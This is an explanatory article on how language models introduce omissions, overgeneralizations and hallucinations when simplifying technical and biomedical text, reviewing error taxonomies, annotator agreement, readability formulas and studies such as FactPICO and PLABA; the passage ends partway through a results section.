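# Factual errors introduced when language models simplify technical text

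## What simplification is and what it means for the result to be accurate

Text simplification is rewriting a text so that people without specialist training can read it, without changing its meaning. Editors, doctors and science writers have long done this by hand. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now do it in seconds for a medical abstract, a contract clause or a scan report. The result usually reads well, but it may not mean what the original meant. A model can leave out a warning, turn "may help" into "helps" or add a wrong definition. The people who need the simple version are the least able to notice these errors.

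Researchers most often have patients in mind as the readers of simplified text. Ondov, Xia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lessons from the TREC Plain Language Adaptation of Biomedical Abstracts (PLABA) track* that health websites for the public take a lot of work to update, so they typically lack the newest findings. Patients who want those findings have to read papers written for researchers.

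Some organisations also have a legal duty to produce texts for lay readers. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) requires the sponsor of a clinical trial, the company or institution responsible for it, to submit a summary of the results within a year of the trial's end, along with a version that laypeople can understand. Annex V lists ten items for the lay version, including who took part, which side effects occurred and how often, and the overall results. The duty took effect in January 2022, according to *How Plain Language Summaries Created Under EU CTR Can Help Shape NIH*, a September 2026 guest column in Clinical Leader. The column also describes a somewhat similar UK policy, in place since April 2026, and a draft policy from the US National Institutes of Health, open for comment since August 2026.

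### Simplifying, summarizing and explaining

Simplification changes the wording of the source (the original technical text) but keeps its content. Summarization drops content, and explanation adds it. Ardila and Kakarmath (2025) make the same distinctions in *Making complex text understandable*, which describes Google's simplification system. The tasks overlap in practice, since a simplifier also shortens sentences, but they are not interchangeable. *Can summarization approximate simplification?* (2025) treats paragraph-by-paragraph summaries as a possible first draft for a human simplifier, not a substitute for one.

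A plain language summary, a short account of a study or review for lay readers, mixes all three. (In the drug industry, "lay summary" generally means the version for trial results and "plain language summary" the version for publications, though DIA Global Forum's *New Requirements for Lay Language Summaries of Clinical Trials Are Here* notes that people often use the terms interchangeably.) In *Retrieval Augmentation of Large Language Models for Lay Language Generation*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2022) collected 62,886 scientific abstracts from 12 journals, each with a lay summary by the paper's authors or another expert. One abstract opens with conflicting clinical reports of Zika virus RNA in breast milk. Its lay summary adds explanation, opening with the outbreak in Brazil four years earlier and later noting that finding a virus's RNA does not mean that intact virus is present. The lay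 summaries also involve plenty of summarization. Abstracts from Cochrane, an organisation that publishes reviews of medical evidence, averaged 624 tokens (words or pieces of words), and their lay summaries 334.

Guo and colleagues had two annotators check 250 passages from expert-written lay summaries, using a subset chosen as likely to contain background material. In 62.8% of the passages, the annotators found information that was not in the matching part of the abstract. Most of it was motivation for the research, and definitions were about half as common. Because of how the subset was chosen, 62.8% is not a rate for lay summaries in general, but the finding does show that experts who write for the public routinely go beyond the source. *Automated Lay Language Summarization of Biomedical Scientific Reviews* (2020) describes the same habit in Cochrane's summaries, whose writers explain how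 common or deadly a condition is and define terms such as "randomized control trials".

What counts as an error depends on what the model was asked to do, and two systems from 2026 gave their models nearly opposite instructions. *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track* (2026) prompted OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write like a Cochrane summary writer, delete confidence intervals (the range of effects compatible with the data) and similar statistics, keep the numbers of studies and participants, and explain nothing. The prompt for personalized summaries in *ReLay* (2026) required background knowledge on any technical term the reader had asked about, even where the abstract had none. Defining "placebo" would therefore be an error in the first system but be required in the second if the reader had asked about the word.

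### Five ways to treat a hard term

Much simplification happens at single words. For PLABA, a shared task in which research teams rewrote biomedical abstracts, biomedical informatics experts studied how human writers handled difficult terms and settled on five operations. In *JEBS*, Xia, Unde and colleagues (2025) then counted these operations in human rewrites of 400 abstracts, which contained 21,595 replacements in all. Most of the examples below come from Ondov and colleagues.

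| Operation | What happens to the term | Example | Share of human replacements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitute | A common synonym takes its place | "myocardial infarction" becomes "heart attack" | 64.7% |
| Explain | It stays, with a definition | "duodenum" becomes "duodenum (the first part of the small intestine)" | 19.3% |
| Omit | It disappears | "the drug, a COX-2 inhibitor, reduced pain" becomes "the drug reduced pain" | 9.1% |
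| Generalize | A broader term takes its place | "nucleic acid amplification test" becomes "lab test" | 6.3% |
| Exemplify | It stays, with familiar examples | "neurodegenerative diseases" gains "such as Parkinson's" | 0.6% |

Substitution is the safest of these methods when a true synonym exists, but often none does. Whether the others work depends heavily on context. Xia and colleagues give the case of "pars plana vitrectomy", an eye operation, which one writer reduced to "surgery". That works if the operation is incidental to the study, but not if the study compares it with another surgical technique, because "surgery" covers both. Examples can also mislead, as "such as Parkinson's" would in an account of a trial that enrolled only people with Alzheimer's disease. Some examples don't help, as when a writer illustrates "nitrosoureas" with "carmustine, lomustine, and streptozotocin". Definitions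 lengthen the text and may introduce more jargon.

Several operations are often valid for the same term. Ondov and colleagues give this as the reason two annotators agreed only moderately when they labelled which operation each writer had used, with an F1 score of 0.46 where 1 would be perfect. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) arranges such strategies along a line, with omission at one end, explanation at the other and unchanged text in the middle. This is the same difference as between summarizing and explaining, on a smaller scale, and a writer moves along the line many times within one abstract.

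### Trials, reviews and a running example

Researchers often test simplification on reports of medical studies, many of them randomized trials or systematic reviews. In a randomized trial, researchers assign participants by chance to a treatment or a comparison group, so that a later difference between the groups probably comes from the treatment. A systematic review gathers all the studies on one question that meet stated criteria and weighs or pools their results. Medical researchers divide a trial's question into four parts: population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO).

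Take this invented sentence from a trial's abstract:

> In adults with type two diabetes, the drug may slightly reduce pain at twelve weeks compared with placebo.

The population is adults with type two diabetes, the intervention is the drug, the comparator is placebo and the outcome is pain at twelve weeks. Two more words matter: "may" marks how sure the researchers are, and "slightly" gives the size of the effect. Words and phrases that limit a claim in any of these ways are qualifiers. Now take a shorter version:

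> The drug reduces pain.

Nothing in the simplified version is invented, but it covers children and people without diabetes, sets no time limit, and omits both the uncertainty and the small size of the effect. This is an overgeneralization, a claim broader than the one in the source. It also resembles what linguists call a generic, an unquantified statement about a whole category, such as "statins reduce heart attacks". Readers have to guess how many people such a statement covers.

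### Faithful and factual

A simplified text is faithful if the source supports it, and factual if it is true, whether or not the source contains it. Researchers often test faithfulness by checking whether the source entails the simplified text, meaning that the simplified text must be true if the source is. The long sentence about the drug does not entail the short one, so the short one is unfaithful. It could still turn out to be factual if later trials showed that the drug relieves pain in everybody.

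*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example of a detail that is factual but not faithful to the source. A BBC article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London, but didn't mention the year of the election. The human summary and one of the machine summaries both correctly gave the year as 2016, which could not be inferred from the article.

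A simplification can be faithful to its source and still be false if the source is wrong. Suppose a model simplifies an old abstract that attributes stomach ulcers to stress. "Stress causes stomach ulcers" matches the abstract, so a check against the source won't find an error, even though a bacterium or common painkillers cause most stomach ulcers.

Human writers do not meet the standard of strict faithfulness either. Maynez and colleagues had annotators compare 500 BBC articles with one-sentence summaries by the BBC's own journalists, and 76.9% of the summaries contained something the article did not support. The figure is inflated because each summary was the article's introductory sentence, which often contained facts that the rest of the article did not repeat. A journalist who writes "President Obama" when the article has only "Obama" has done nothing wrong. Maynez and colleagues accept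 unsupported content, which researchers call hallucination, as long as it is true and improves the summary. They also report that the field had no consensus on this.

In their own results, more than 90% of what the summarization systems of the time added from outside the article was wrong, which gave little support for tolerating such additions. A year later, *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) found that much hallucinated content was true and could supply useful background. Both studies predate current language models, so their rates are out of date, but the disagreement over the standard still matters because plain language summaries often need added explanation to be useful to their readers.

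For medical text, Ondov and colleagues told their judges to measure faithfulness against the abstract rather than general medical consensus, because they wanted to preserve the nuanced findings of individual studies and considered consensus partly subjective. In the first year of the task, the judges scored the accuracy of definitions separately, so that a correct definition of "placebo" would not have to count as a departure from the source. They also scored completeness separately from faithfulness. A text can mislead even when every sentence in it is faithful, for instance if it reports the pain relief but leaves out the side effects. Leaving out information counts as an omission if the reader needed it.

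### The Flesch-Kincaid grade

Studies of simplification also need a measure of how easy the result is to read, and a common one is the Flesch-Kincaid grade, which expresses difficulty as a US school grade:

grade = 0.39 × (words / sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables / words) − 15.59

The formula came from a US Navy project. In *Derivation of New Readability Formulas*, Kincaid, Fishburne and colleagues (1975) tested 531 enlisted personnel on 18 passages from training manuals, with every fifth word blanked out. A passage received a given grade if half the people who read at that grade filled in at least 35% of the blanks correctly. The researchers then used regression to predict those grades from simple counts of the text.

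The score depends only on sentence length and word length. Below are the scores for the running example, including a third version that splits the sentence and keeps every limit.

| Version | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In adults with type two diabetes, the drug may slightly reduce pain at twelve weeks compared with placebo. | 18 | 1 | 27 | 9.1 |
| The drug reduces pain. | 4 | 1 | 6 | 3.7 |
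| The drug may slightly reduce pain at twelve weeks. This is compared with placebo. The result is for adults with type two diabetes. | 23 | 3 | 33 | 4.3 |

The original and the four-word version both have 1.5 syllables per word, so the second term of the formula is 17.7 for each. The whole improvement of about five and a half grades comes from cutting 14 words, and those words limited the claim. The third version is clumsy, but it keeps all the limits and still gets most of the improvement. Faithful and unfaithful texts can therefore both get a low grade, so the score can't be used to distinguish them.

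The Flesch-Kincaid grade also doesn't measure whether a text makes sense. Replacing "diabetes" with "the" in the original sentence lowers the grade from 9.1 to 7.2. Tanprasert and Kauchak (2021), in *Flesch-Kincaid is Not a Text Simplification Evaluation Metric*, systematically made similar changes to the output of older simplification systems. For one system, inserting a period at a random place in every sentence lowered the average grade from 5.0 to 1.4, and also replacing the longest word of each sentence with "the" lowered it to 0.2. They advise against using the grade to measure quality and recommend using its components, such as average sentence length, to understand what a system is doing to the text.

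## How errors are classified and how often each kind appears

Readability formulas can't detect a missing qualifier, so to measure error rates, researchers have people compare simplified texts with their sources and label what changed. The rates depend heavily on the labels used. A 2022 scheme has three labels, and a 2025 scheme has fourteen.

### Insertion, deletion and substitution

In *Evaluating Factuality in Text Simplification*, Devaraj, Sheffield and colleagues (2022) sorted errors by what happened to the information.

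| Category | Source | Simplified version | What suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | We took a trip last week. | We took a trip to Alaska last week. | Precision |
| Deletion | Yesterday I bought a bagel. | I bought it. | Recall |
| Substitution | The shelter has 100 cats and 200 dogs. | The shelter has 200 cats and 200 dogs. | Accuracy |

Precision is the share of the simplified text's content that the source also contains, and recall is the share of the source's content that the simplified text keeps. A substitution alters information from the source, so it is a failure of accuracy. Because one sentence can contain several kinds of error, annotators graded every sentence on all three categories and marked gibberish separately. Grade 0 means no change or a trivial one, grade 1 means a real change that preserves the main idea, and grade 2 means a change that doesn't preserve it.

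A good simplification drops some details and may add a definition, so perfect precision and recall are not the goal. Devaraj and colleagues use "error" for every change the scheme picks up, including changes that may be acceptable in some systems. In one of their grade 1 deletions, a sentence about a musician's records loses two song titles that few readers would miss.

They first applied the scheme to human-written text from two collections commonly used to train and test simplification systems. Wikilarge pairs sentences from English Wikipedia with sentences from Simple English Wikipedia, and Newsela pairs sentences from news stories with professional rewrites. Three crowd workers graded each pair, and the majority decided the grade. The table gives the results for 359 test pairs from Wikilarge and 400 from Newsela.

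| Category | Wikilarge, grade 1 | Wikilarge, grade 2 | Newsela, grade 1 | Newsela, grade 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 6.3% | 0.3% | 20.2% | 11.1% |
| Deletion | 18.0% | 3.5% | 40.8% | 42.9% |
| Substitution | 6.7% | 0.9% | 3.8% | 0.8% |

Severe deletions appeared in 42.9% of the Newsela pairs and 3.5% of the Wikilarge pairs. In one Newsela pair, the original is a creative director's remark about how expensive it is to make sausage, but the simplified sentence keeps only what had been a subordinate clause: "The company is working on several projects in China and Asia." Deleting just a few words can also be severe. One Wikilarge sentence allows people to add certain cover texts "in the Modified Version" of a document. The simplified sentence omits those four words, so it seems to allow the additions in the unmodified version too.

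The Newsela figure overstates how much readers lost. Newsela's editors rewrote whole articles and could move a fact to a neighbouring sentence, but the annotators graded one sentence pair at a time, so they could count a moved fact as a deletion. The study also used only the simplest of Newsela's four reading levels, where heavy cutting is expected. On average, simplified sentences with a severe deletion were about half as long as their originals, while those with no deletion were slightly longer than their originals.

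Models trained on such pairs seem to learn to delete. Devaraj and colleagues graded the output of five systems, all older than ChatGPT. T5, a Google model they trained for the task, made severe deletions in 3.2% of its Wikilarge sentences and 26.9% of its Newsela sentences, compared with 3.5% and 42.9% for the human writers. Substitutions were generally more common in the systems' output than in the human text, so the researchers attribute them to the models. A system called Access changed information in 26.8% of its Wikilarge sentences, compared with 7.6% for the human writers. T5 was an exception, at 1.6%. The standard automatic score for simplification barely correlated with any of these errors.

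A small medical test had worse results. One of the researchers, a linguistics student, checked ten paragraphs that a model had simplified from Cochrane abstracts. All ten had lost information, and three contained at least one severe error. One abstract described two trials with a total of 1,300 patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal nerve disease. The simplified text kept the number of patients but left out the disease.

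Another abstract reported no difference in operating time or complication rates. The model wrote that the evidence was not enough to determine whether there was an important difference. The paper lists this error as an insertion in its main text and as a substitution in its appendix. Both labels are defensible, because the doubt about the evidence is new and replaces a finding.

*An In-depth Evaluation of Large Language Models in Sentence Simplification* (2024) found fewer faulty simplifications from OpenAI's GPT-4 than from Control-T5, an earlier system. Its error rates cannot be compared with those of Devaraj and colleagues because it uses different error labels, including failure to simplify a hard word or sentence structure.

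### Errors as sets of facts

In *Resource for Error Analysis in Text Simplification*, Vendeville, Ermakova and De Loor (2025) sort 14 kinds of error into four groups. Fluency errors are faults of language, such as bad grammar. Alignment errors are faults of format, such as a leftover piece of the prompt. Information errors concern whether the text is true and on topic, and simplification errors concern what the model left out, added or reworded. The researchers define information and simplification errors mathematically.

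Their unit is the fact, written as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (aspirin, reduces, heart attacks). S is the set of facts in the source, G is the set in the generated text, and I is the set of facts important to the simplification's purpose. Some important facts may be missing from the source, such as a definition the reader needs. In the formulas below, A ∩ B means the facts in both A and B, and A \ B means the facts in A but not in B.

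A source fact that is missing from the generated text can fall into one of two sets:

- Loss of informative content = (S ∩ I) \ G. The fact was important, so this is an error.
- Summarization = (S \ I) \ G. The fact was unimportant, so this is good editing.

New facts are also divided by importance. Important ones belong to (G ∩ I) \ S, which the researchers call clarification and do not count as an error. Unimportant ones are out-of-scope generation. The published formula for this error, G \ I, omits the condition that the fact is new, so a minor detail kept from the source would also count as an error. The formula that matches the written definition is (G \ I) \ S.

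For information errors, Vendeville and colleagues assume that everything in the source is true. Let T be the facts that are on topic, C the facts that the source contradicts and F the facts that are false:

- Topic shift = G \ T.
- Faithfulness hallucination = G ∩ T ∩ C.
- Factuality hallucination = (G ∩ T ∩ F) \ C.

Suppose the source reports that researchers are focusing on autonomous vehicles. "Researchers are not at all interested in autonomous vehicles" is a faithfulness hallucination, because it contradicts the source. Adding that autonomous vehicles can fly is a factuality hallucination, because it is false and the source doesn't address it. Text is usually called unfaithful if the source doesn't support it, but here an unsupported addition is a faithfulness hallucination only if it contradicts the source.

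Overgeneralization involves a pair of facts that differ in one element. The model has replaced the source's element with a broader one, and the source fact does not imply the new fact:

e_src ⊂ e_gen, and f_src ⇏ f_gen

Here e stands for the element and f for the whole fact. The second condition separates harmless generalization from error. Changing "the patient took ibuprofen" to "the patient took a painkiller" is harmless because the first implies the second. But "ibuprofen reduces inflammation" does not imply "painkillers reduce inflammation", since paracetamol has little effect on inflammation. The researchers' written definition requires the new fact to contradict the source, while their formula requires only that it doesn't follow from the source. The formula is the better test, because a claim about all painkillers does not contradict a claim about one of them. Overspecification is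 the reverse error, as when "wildlife" becomes "polar bears".

### What annotators found in the 2024 systems

Ten annotators applied the labels to 2,659 simplified sentences from abstracts in medicine, telecoms, artificial intelligence and other fields. The sentences came from language-model systems that research teams had entered in the 2024 SimpleText track, a shared task on simplifying scientific text. A sentence could have several labels.

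| Group | Error | Share of sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Simplification | Loss of informative content | 19.56% |
| Simplification | Out-of-scope generation | 15.72% |
| Simplification | Overgeneralization | 11.51% |
| Simplification | Overspecification | 5.11% |
| Information | Faithfulness hallucination | 13.54% |
| Information | Topic shift | 5.72% |
| Information | Factuality hallucination | 0.86% |
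| Fluency | Punctuation or minor grammar error | 9.06% |
| Fluency | Syntax error | 7.18% |
| Fluency | Random text | 5.34% |
| Fluency | Repetition | 4.21% |
| Fluency | Self-contradiction | 0.86% |
| Alignment | Leftover or invented prompt text | 3.61% |
| Alignment | Wrong format | 1.77% |

Overall, 69.16% of the sentences had at least one error. That is not the share with a changed meaning, because a sentence with a stray row of periods counts too. At least one simplification error appeared in 43.89% of sentences and at least one information error in 19.10%. Depending on how far those groups overlap, the share with either kind lies between about 44% and 63%. The scheme also has no grades of severity, unlike that of Devaraj and colleagues, so a reversed finding counts the same as a misplaced comma. (Google's simplification system uses a weighted list of errors instead.)

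Factuality hallucinations are rare partly because the scheme uses other labels for false statements that contradict the source or stray off topic. Some annotators were master's students in translation and technical writing, who may also have missed false statements about telecoms or medicine.

The annotators can't have applied the set definitions literally. Under those definitions, important facts are true and on topic, so every information error is also a new, unimportant fact and should count as out-of-scope generation. But 508 sentences had an information error, and only 418 had the out-of-scope label. The written guidelines describe out-of-scope generation more loosely, as text that doesn't belong in a simplification, such as an opinion about the source or a continuation of it.

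Continuations, which are whole unsupported sentences added to a simplification, were a common problem in 2024. *Overview of the CLEF 2025 SimpleText Task 2* (Vendeville, Bakker and colleagues, 2025) reports that 17 of 36 submissions added them for at least 10% of their inputs, and seven did so for at least half. One system simplified an abstract about enlarging digital images and added that the methods "are designed to help people with mental health problems". According to the organisers, a model given a single sentence finishes simplifying it and then carries on with whatever would probably come next. The additions are often plausible, which makes them hard to spot.

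In 2025, one system built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 added unsupported sentences for 394 of 9,160 inputs (4%). This count comes from an automatic comparison of source and output, which the organisers describe as an imperfect proxy.

A looser definition can produce a far higher rate from similar material. For a different part of the 2025 task, the organisers labelled a sentence "spurious" if more than 10% of its tokens had no match in the source, and 89.8% of 3,379 test sentences met that definition. Ordinary rewording can push a sentence over the 10% threshold, so the figure is a poor measure of how many sentences would mislead a reader.

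### How far the annotators agreed

To test the labels, Vendeville and colleagues had five annotators judge the same 104 sentences, a sample meant to cover every kind of error. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers generally consider values above 0.60 to be substantial agreement, and every group scored well below that.

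| Judgement | Kappa for all five annotators | Sentences on which all five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment error | 0.45 | 76.8% |
| Fluency error | 0.38 | 67.3% |
| No error | 0.34 | 38.9% |
| Simplification error | 0.26 | 25.2% |
| Information error | 0.02 | 47.3% |

In the last row, kappa is almost zero even though all five annotators agreed on nearly half the sentences. This can happen when a label is uncommon. If five people each applied a label at random to 14% of the sentences, they would still all agree on about 47% of them, nearly always that the label did not apply. When some sentences appeared twice, three of the five annotators changed their labels on at least one, and one of them gave the same labels only 56% of the time.

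The 13.54% for faithfulness hallucinations is therefore a rough figure, and the gap between it and the 11.51% for overgeneralization is too small to show which error is more common. Annotators in the 2022 study also agreed least about substitutions, which are changes of meaning. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure of agreement, was 0.639 for deletion, 0.425 for insertion and 0.200 for substitution, though the rarity of substitutions may have lowered the last figure.

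The SimpleText task used the 14 kinds of error in 2025, but the 2026 edition has five categories of overgeneration, including leaked instructions and ungrounded injection, according to *Writerslogic at the CLEF 2026 SimpleText Track*. Overgeneration refers to what a model adds, so rates from the 2026 edition will not show how often models leave out something important.

### The running example under both schemes

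The invented sentence from a trial's abstract, cut down to "The drug reduces pain", shows where the schemes differ.

| Missing words | Scheme of Devaraj and colleagues | Scheme of Vendeville and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| "in adults with type two diabetes" | Deletion | Overgeneralization, loss of content or both |
| "at twelve weeks" | Deletion | Overgeneralization, loss of content or both |
| "compared with placebo" | Deletion | Loss of content, if the reader needs it |
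| "slightly" | Deletion | Loss of content, if the reader needs it |
| "may" | Deletion or substitution | Overgeneralization |

Under the 2022 scheme, the short version has no insertions, so its precision looks perfect even though the source does not support the claim. An annotator who thinks the main idea is that the drug helps with pain would grade the deletion 1, while one who thinks it is that the drug might help one group of patients a little would grade it 2.

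Qualifiers are hard to classify under the 2025 scheme because a triple has no obvious place for them. An annotator could treat the population as part of the object, "pain in adults with type two diabetes", and label its replacement with "pain" as overgeneralization. Another could record the population as a separate fact, (participants, had, type two diabetes), and label its disappearance as loss of content. The published guidelines do not settle the matter, because they give the same three examples under both labels. In one, a finding that aspirin reduced heart attacks only in patients over 50 becomes "It reduces the risk of heart attack."

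The removal of "may" is even harder to classify. Drugs that reduce pain are a subset of drugs that may reduce pain, so removing the word narrows the category, which the formula defines as overspecification. The table counts it as overgeneralization because it follows the written guidelines, which list omitted qualifiers under that heading (and, confusingly, repeat the same list under overspecification).

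### Important to whom?

A deletion is an error only if it removes a fact from I, the set of important facts, which depends on the reader. For example, a patient choosing between the painkiller tested in a trial and ibuprofen needs the words "compared with placebo", because a trial against placebo can't show which of the two drugs works better. Leaving those words out is then loss of content. If a reader only wants to know what the trial was about, the comparator is outside I, and the scheme classifies the same deletion as summarization, which it counts as good editing.

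Whether an addition counts as an error also depends on the reader, since a definition can be a clarification for one reader and out-of-scope generation for another. Vendeville and colleagues acknowledge that judging loss of content and out-of-scope generation requires a proper account of what each audience needs. In their guidelines, they tell annotators to consider the audience but don't specify one, so the 19.56% for lost content partly reflects which readers the annotators had in mind.

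## Whether simpler text is less accurate

Researchers often say that the easier a text is to read, the less faithful it is to its source, and there are good reasons to expect this. A short sentence has less room for conditions such as "in adults with type two diabetes". Explaining a term adds content that is not in the source and may be wrong. Common words also tend to be less precise than the technical terms they replace. In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers found a model's rewrites easier to understand than the original summaries in 73 of 92 judgements. However, the model sometimes lost precision by paraphrasing terms such as "NP-hard", a label for a class of difficult computing problems.

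The word "trade-off" can refer to three claims that need different evidence. The first is that models that write more simply are less accurate than other models. The second is that a given model makes more errors when it aims at a lower reading level. The third and strongest is that no person or machine can simplify a text without making it less accurate. Much of the published evidence compares models with each other, which can't settle the second or third claim because models differ in much more than how simply they write.

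### FactPICO

In *FactPICO*, Joseph, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported a clear trade-off between simplicity and factuality. They randomly chose 115 abstracts, nearly all of randomized trials, excluding any that already had a human-written plain language summary in PubMed. Three models summarized every abstract, producing 345 summaries. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4 and two small open models with 7 billion parameters each, Meta's Llama-2 and Stanford's Alpaca.

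Two fifth-year medical students rated how well each summary conveyed the trial's population, intervention, comparator, outcome and results. A score of 4 meant accurate, 3 meant vague or somewhat inaccurate, 2 meant severely inaccurate or lacking a critical detail, and 1 meant missing. The students discussed their disagreements during the project. On 15 summaries they then rated separately, their agreement (kappa) ranged from 0.56 for the population to 0.80 for the intervention.

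| | Alpaca | GPT-4 | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 3.30 | 3.12 | 2.71 |
| Intervention | 3.70 | 3.52 | 3.40 |
| Comparator | 3.42 | 3.20 | 2.70 |
| Outcome | 3.77 | 3.56 | 3.41 |
| Results | 3.46 | 3.25 | 2.80 |
| **Average accuracy** | **3.53** | **3.33** | **3.00** |
| Fall in Flesch-Kincaid grade | −0.61 | 2.87 | 2.92 |
| Length in tokens (abstracts: 344) | 171 | 163 | 116 |

Alpaca was the most accurate and added the fewest false statements, but its summaries were slightly harder to read than the abstracts. It mostly deleted some of the text and copied the rest. GPT-4 and Llama-2 rephrased the text and lowered its reading level by almost three grades, but they were less accurate.

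There are only three data points, one per model, and they don't fit a simple trade-off between readability and accuracy well. GPT-4's summaries were about 3.5 grades easier than Alpaca's and scored 0.20 lower. Llama-2's were only 0.05 of a grade easier than GPT-4's but scored 0.33 lower, which is more than half of the gap between the best and worst models. The most likely reason is that GPT-4 was a better model than Llama-2. Length may also have contributed, since Llama-2's summaries were almost 30% shorter than GPT-4's and missing content gets the lowest score on the scale.

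The prompts differed too. Joseph and colleagues asked GPT-4 and Llama-2 to write for a fifth grader, but asked Alpaca to make the passage easier for non-native speakers of English. That instruction may partly explain Alpaca's cautious simplifications.

The errors could still be serious. One trial compared general advice on healthy eating with several levels of personalized advice, one of which included a test for a gene relevant to heart health. GPT-4's summary left out the general advice and described a comparison between people with and without the gene. A reader could not tell from the summary what the trial had found.

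### Mistral and Qwen

The more recent *Making Knowledge Accessible* (Githinji, Melliou and colleagues, 2025) compared Mistral-Small 3 (24 billion parameters) with Qwen 2.5 (32 billion). It used the same prompt for both models, asking them to rewrite biomedical abstracts sentence by sentence, and told them not to summarize. The main test material was 750 abstracts that human experts had also rewritten. All the scores are automatic. BERTScore uses a language model to estimate how close each rewrite is in meaning to its source, and SARI compares the rewrite with both the source and the human version.

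| | Human experts | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 12.70 | 11.82 | 11.49 |
| Dale-Chall grade | 9.40 | 12.31 | 12.41 |
| BERTScore (maximum 1) | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Vocabulary kept | 58% | 65% | 43% |
| Length relative to source | 1.09 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| SARI (maximum 100) | n/a | 42.41 | 38.14 |

Qwen's text was a third of a grade easier than Mistral's and slightly further from the source, which is consistent with a trade-off between readability and accuracy. But Mistral's text matched the human experts' on BERTScore and had a lower Flesch-Kincaid grade. Within each model, readability and accuracy were only weakly correlated, from 0.2 to 0.4 for Mistral and from −0.2 to 0.1 for Qwen. Even at 0.4, one score accounts for only 16% of the variation in the other.

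The measures of both accuracy and readability in this comparison are weak. BERTScore falls when a writer rewords a sentence, even if the meaning stays the same, so it tends to make simplified text look less accurate. No person checked the facts. The Dale-Chall readability formula, which checks words against a list of 3,000 that American fourth graders know, reverses the readability ranking and puts the human text about three grades below either model's. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cachola, Khashabi and Dredze, 2025) compared eight readability formulas with people's judgements of plain language summaries and found that most, including Flesch-Kincaid, correlated poorly with those judgements. A trade-off between accuracy and Flesch-Kincaid grade therefore doesn't necessarily mean that text people find easier to read is less accurate.

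### The PLABA shared task

PLABA, the shared task on rewriting biomedical abstracts that ran in 2023 and 2024, avoided both problems because people scored the rewrites for simplicity and accuracy. For each year, Ondov and colleagues chose 40 health questions from consumers and ten abstracts relevant to each question. Teams had to rewrite the abstracts sentence by sentence. They could split or drop a sentence but not merge two, so the format encouraged them to keep content. The FactPICO summaries, in contrast, were at most half as long as their sources.

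In 2023, science writers rated one abstract per question. They judged every sentence for simplicity, but only the three sentences most relevant to the question for accuracy. Each judgement was −1, 0 or 1, and the organisers rescaled the averages to a 0–100 scale. The simplicity score combined sentence structure, terms, the correctness of definitions and fluency, while the accuracy score averaged completeness and faithfulness. In a second round, the raters also scored four sets of human rewrites without knowing which texts people had written. The best system in that round was the organisers' own, a language model that rewrote one sentence at a time with the surrounding text as context.

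| | Simplicity | Completeness | Faithfulness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best system | 91.51 | 98.72 | 96.58 | 97.65 |
| Human set 1 | 97.25 | 92.74 | 93.16 | 92.95 |
| Human set 2 | 96.68 | 96.58 | 97.86 | 97.22 |
| Human set 3 | 90.69 | 96.15 | 94.87 | 95.51 |
| Human set 4 | 89.62 | 99.15 | 99.15 | 99.15 |
| Human average | 93.56 | 96.16 | 96.26 | 96.21 |

The system scored 1.4 points above the human average for accuracy. With only about 120 sentences, that gap amounts to a few ratings and is best treated as a tie. The system scored below the human writers on simplicity, especially for splitting long sentences (83.14 against 89.40). Ondov and colleagues conclude that the top systems rivalled humans in accuracy and completeness but not in simplicity or brevity. The evidence on brevity is weaker because raters did not score it separately until 2024, when there were no human rewrites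 to compare.

Among the human sets, the simplest was the least accurate and the least simple was the most accurate, as expected if simplicity trades off against accuracy. But set 2 was almost as simple as set 1 and over four points more accurate. It was also both simpler and more accurate than set 3, so skill seems to matter among people as well as among models.

In 2024, eight teams entered 19 systems, and annotators rated the output for all 400 abstracts. These five show the range:

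| System | Accuracy | Completeness | Simplicity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAmsterdam_2 | 97.72 | 94.66 | 48.81 | 69.06 |
| um_fhs_2 | 94.47 | 85.88 | 89.09 | 79.30 |
| UM_2 | 93.07 | 81.18 | 92.32 | 87.55 |
| SIB_1 | 81.70 | 73.24 | 87.56 | 73.92 |
| Yseop_2 | 84.24 | 71.32 | 45.00 | 41.77 |

Across all 19 systems, accuracy and simplicity are almost uncorrelated (about 0.06). Yseop_2 was the least simple system and also one of the least accurate. When Ondov and colleagues compared scores abstract by abstract, they similarly found that accuracy was strongly related to completeness but not to simplicity.

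A trade-off does appear among the best systems. No system beat UAmsterdam_2 on accuracy or UM_2 on simplicity. UM_2 scored 43.5 points higher than UAmsterdam_2 on simplicity, but 4.7 points lower on accuracy and 13.5 points lower on completeness. Its simpler text was therefore worse mainly because it left out more information, and less because what remained was inaccurate. Ondov and colleagues recommend favouring more accurate systems even if their output is less simple, partly because even the best systems made errors and some hallucinations found during the task were large and convincing.

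### One model at several reading levels

A cleaner test keeps the model fixed and changes only the reading level. Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025) did this in *MedReadCtrl* with GPT-4 and with an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 that they had trained to write at a requested reading grade. Each model rewrote 30 medical items for grades 2, 5, 8 and 11, and two medical experts rated the accuracy from 1 to 5. The table shows their average ratings over three sets of ten items.

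| Target grade | GPT-4 | Trained Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 4.58 | 4.70 |
| 8 | 4.42 | 4.80 |
| 5 | 4.17 | 4.57 |
| 2 | 4.13 | 4.33 |

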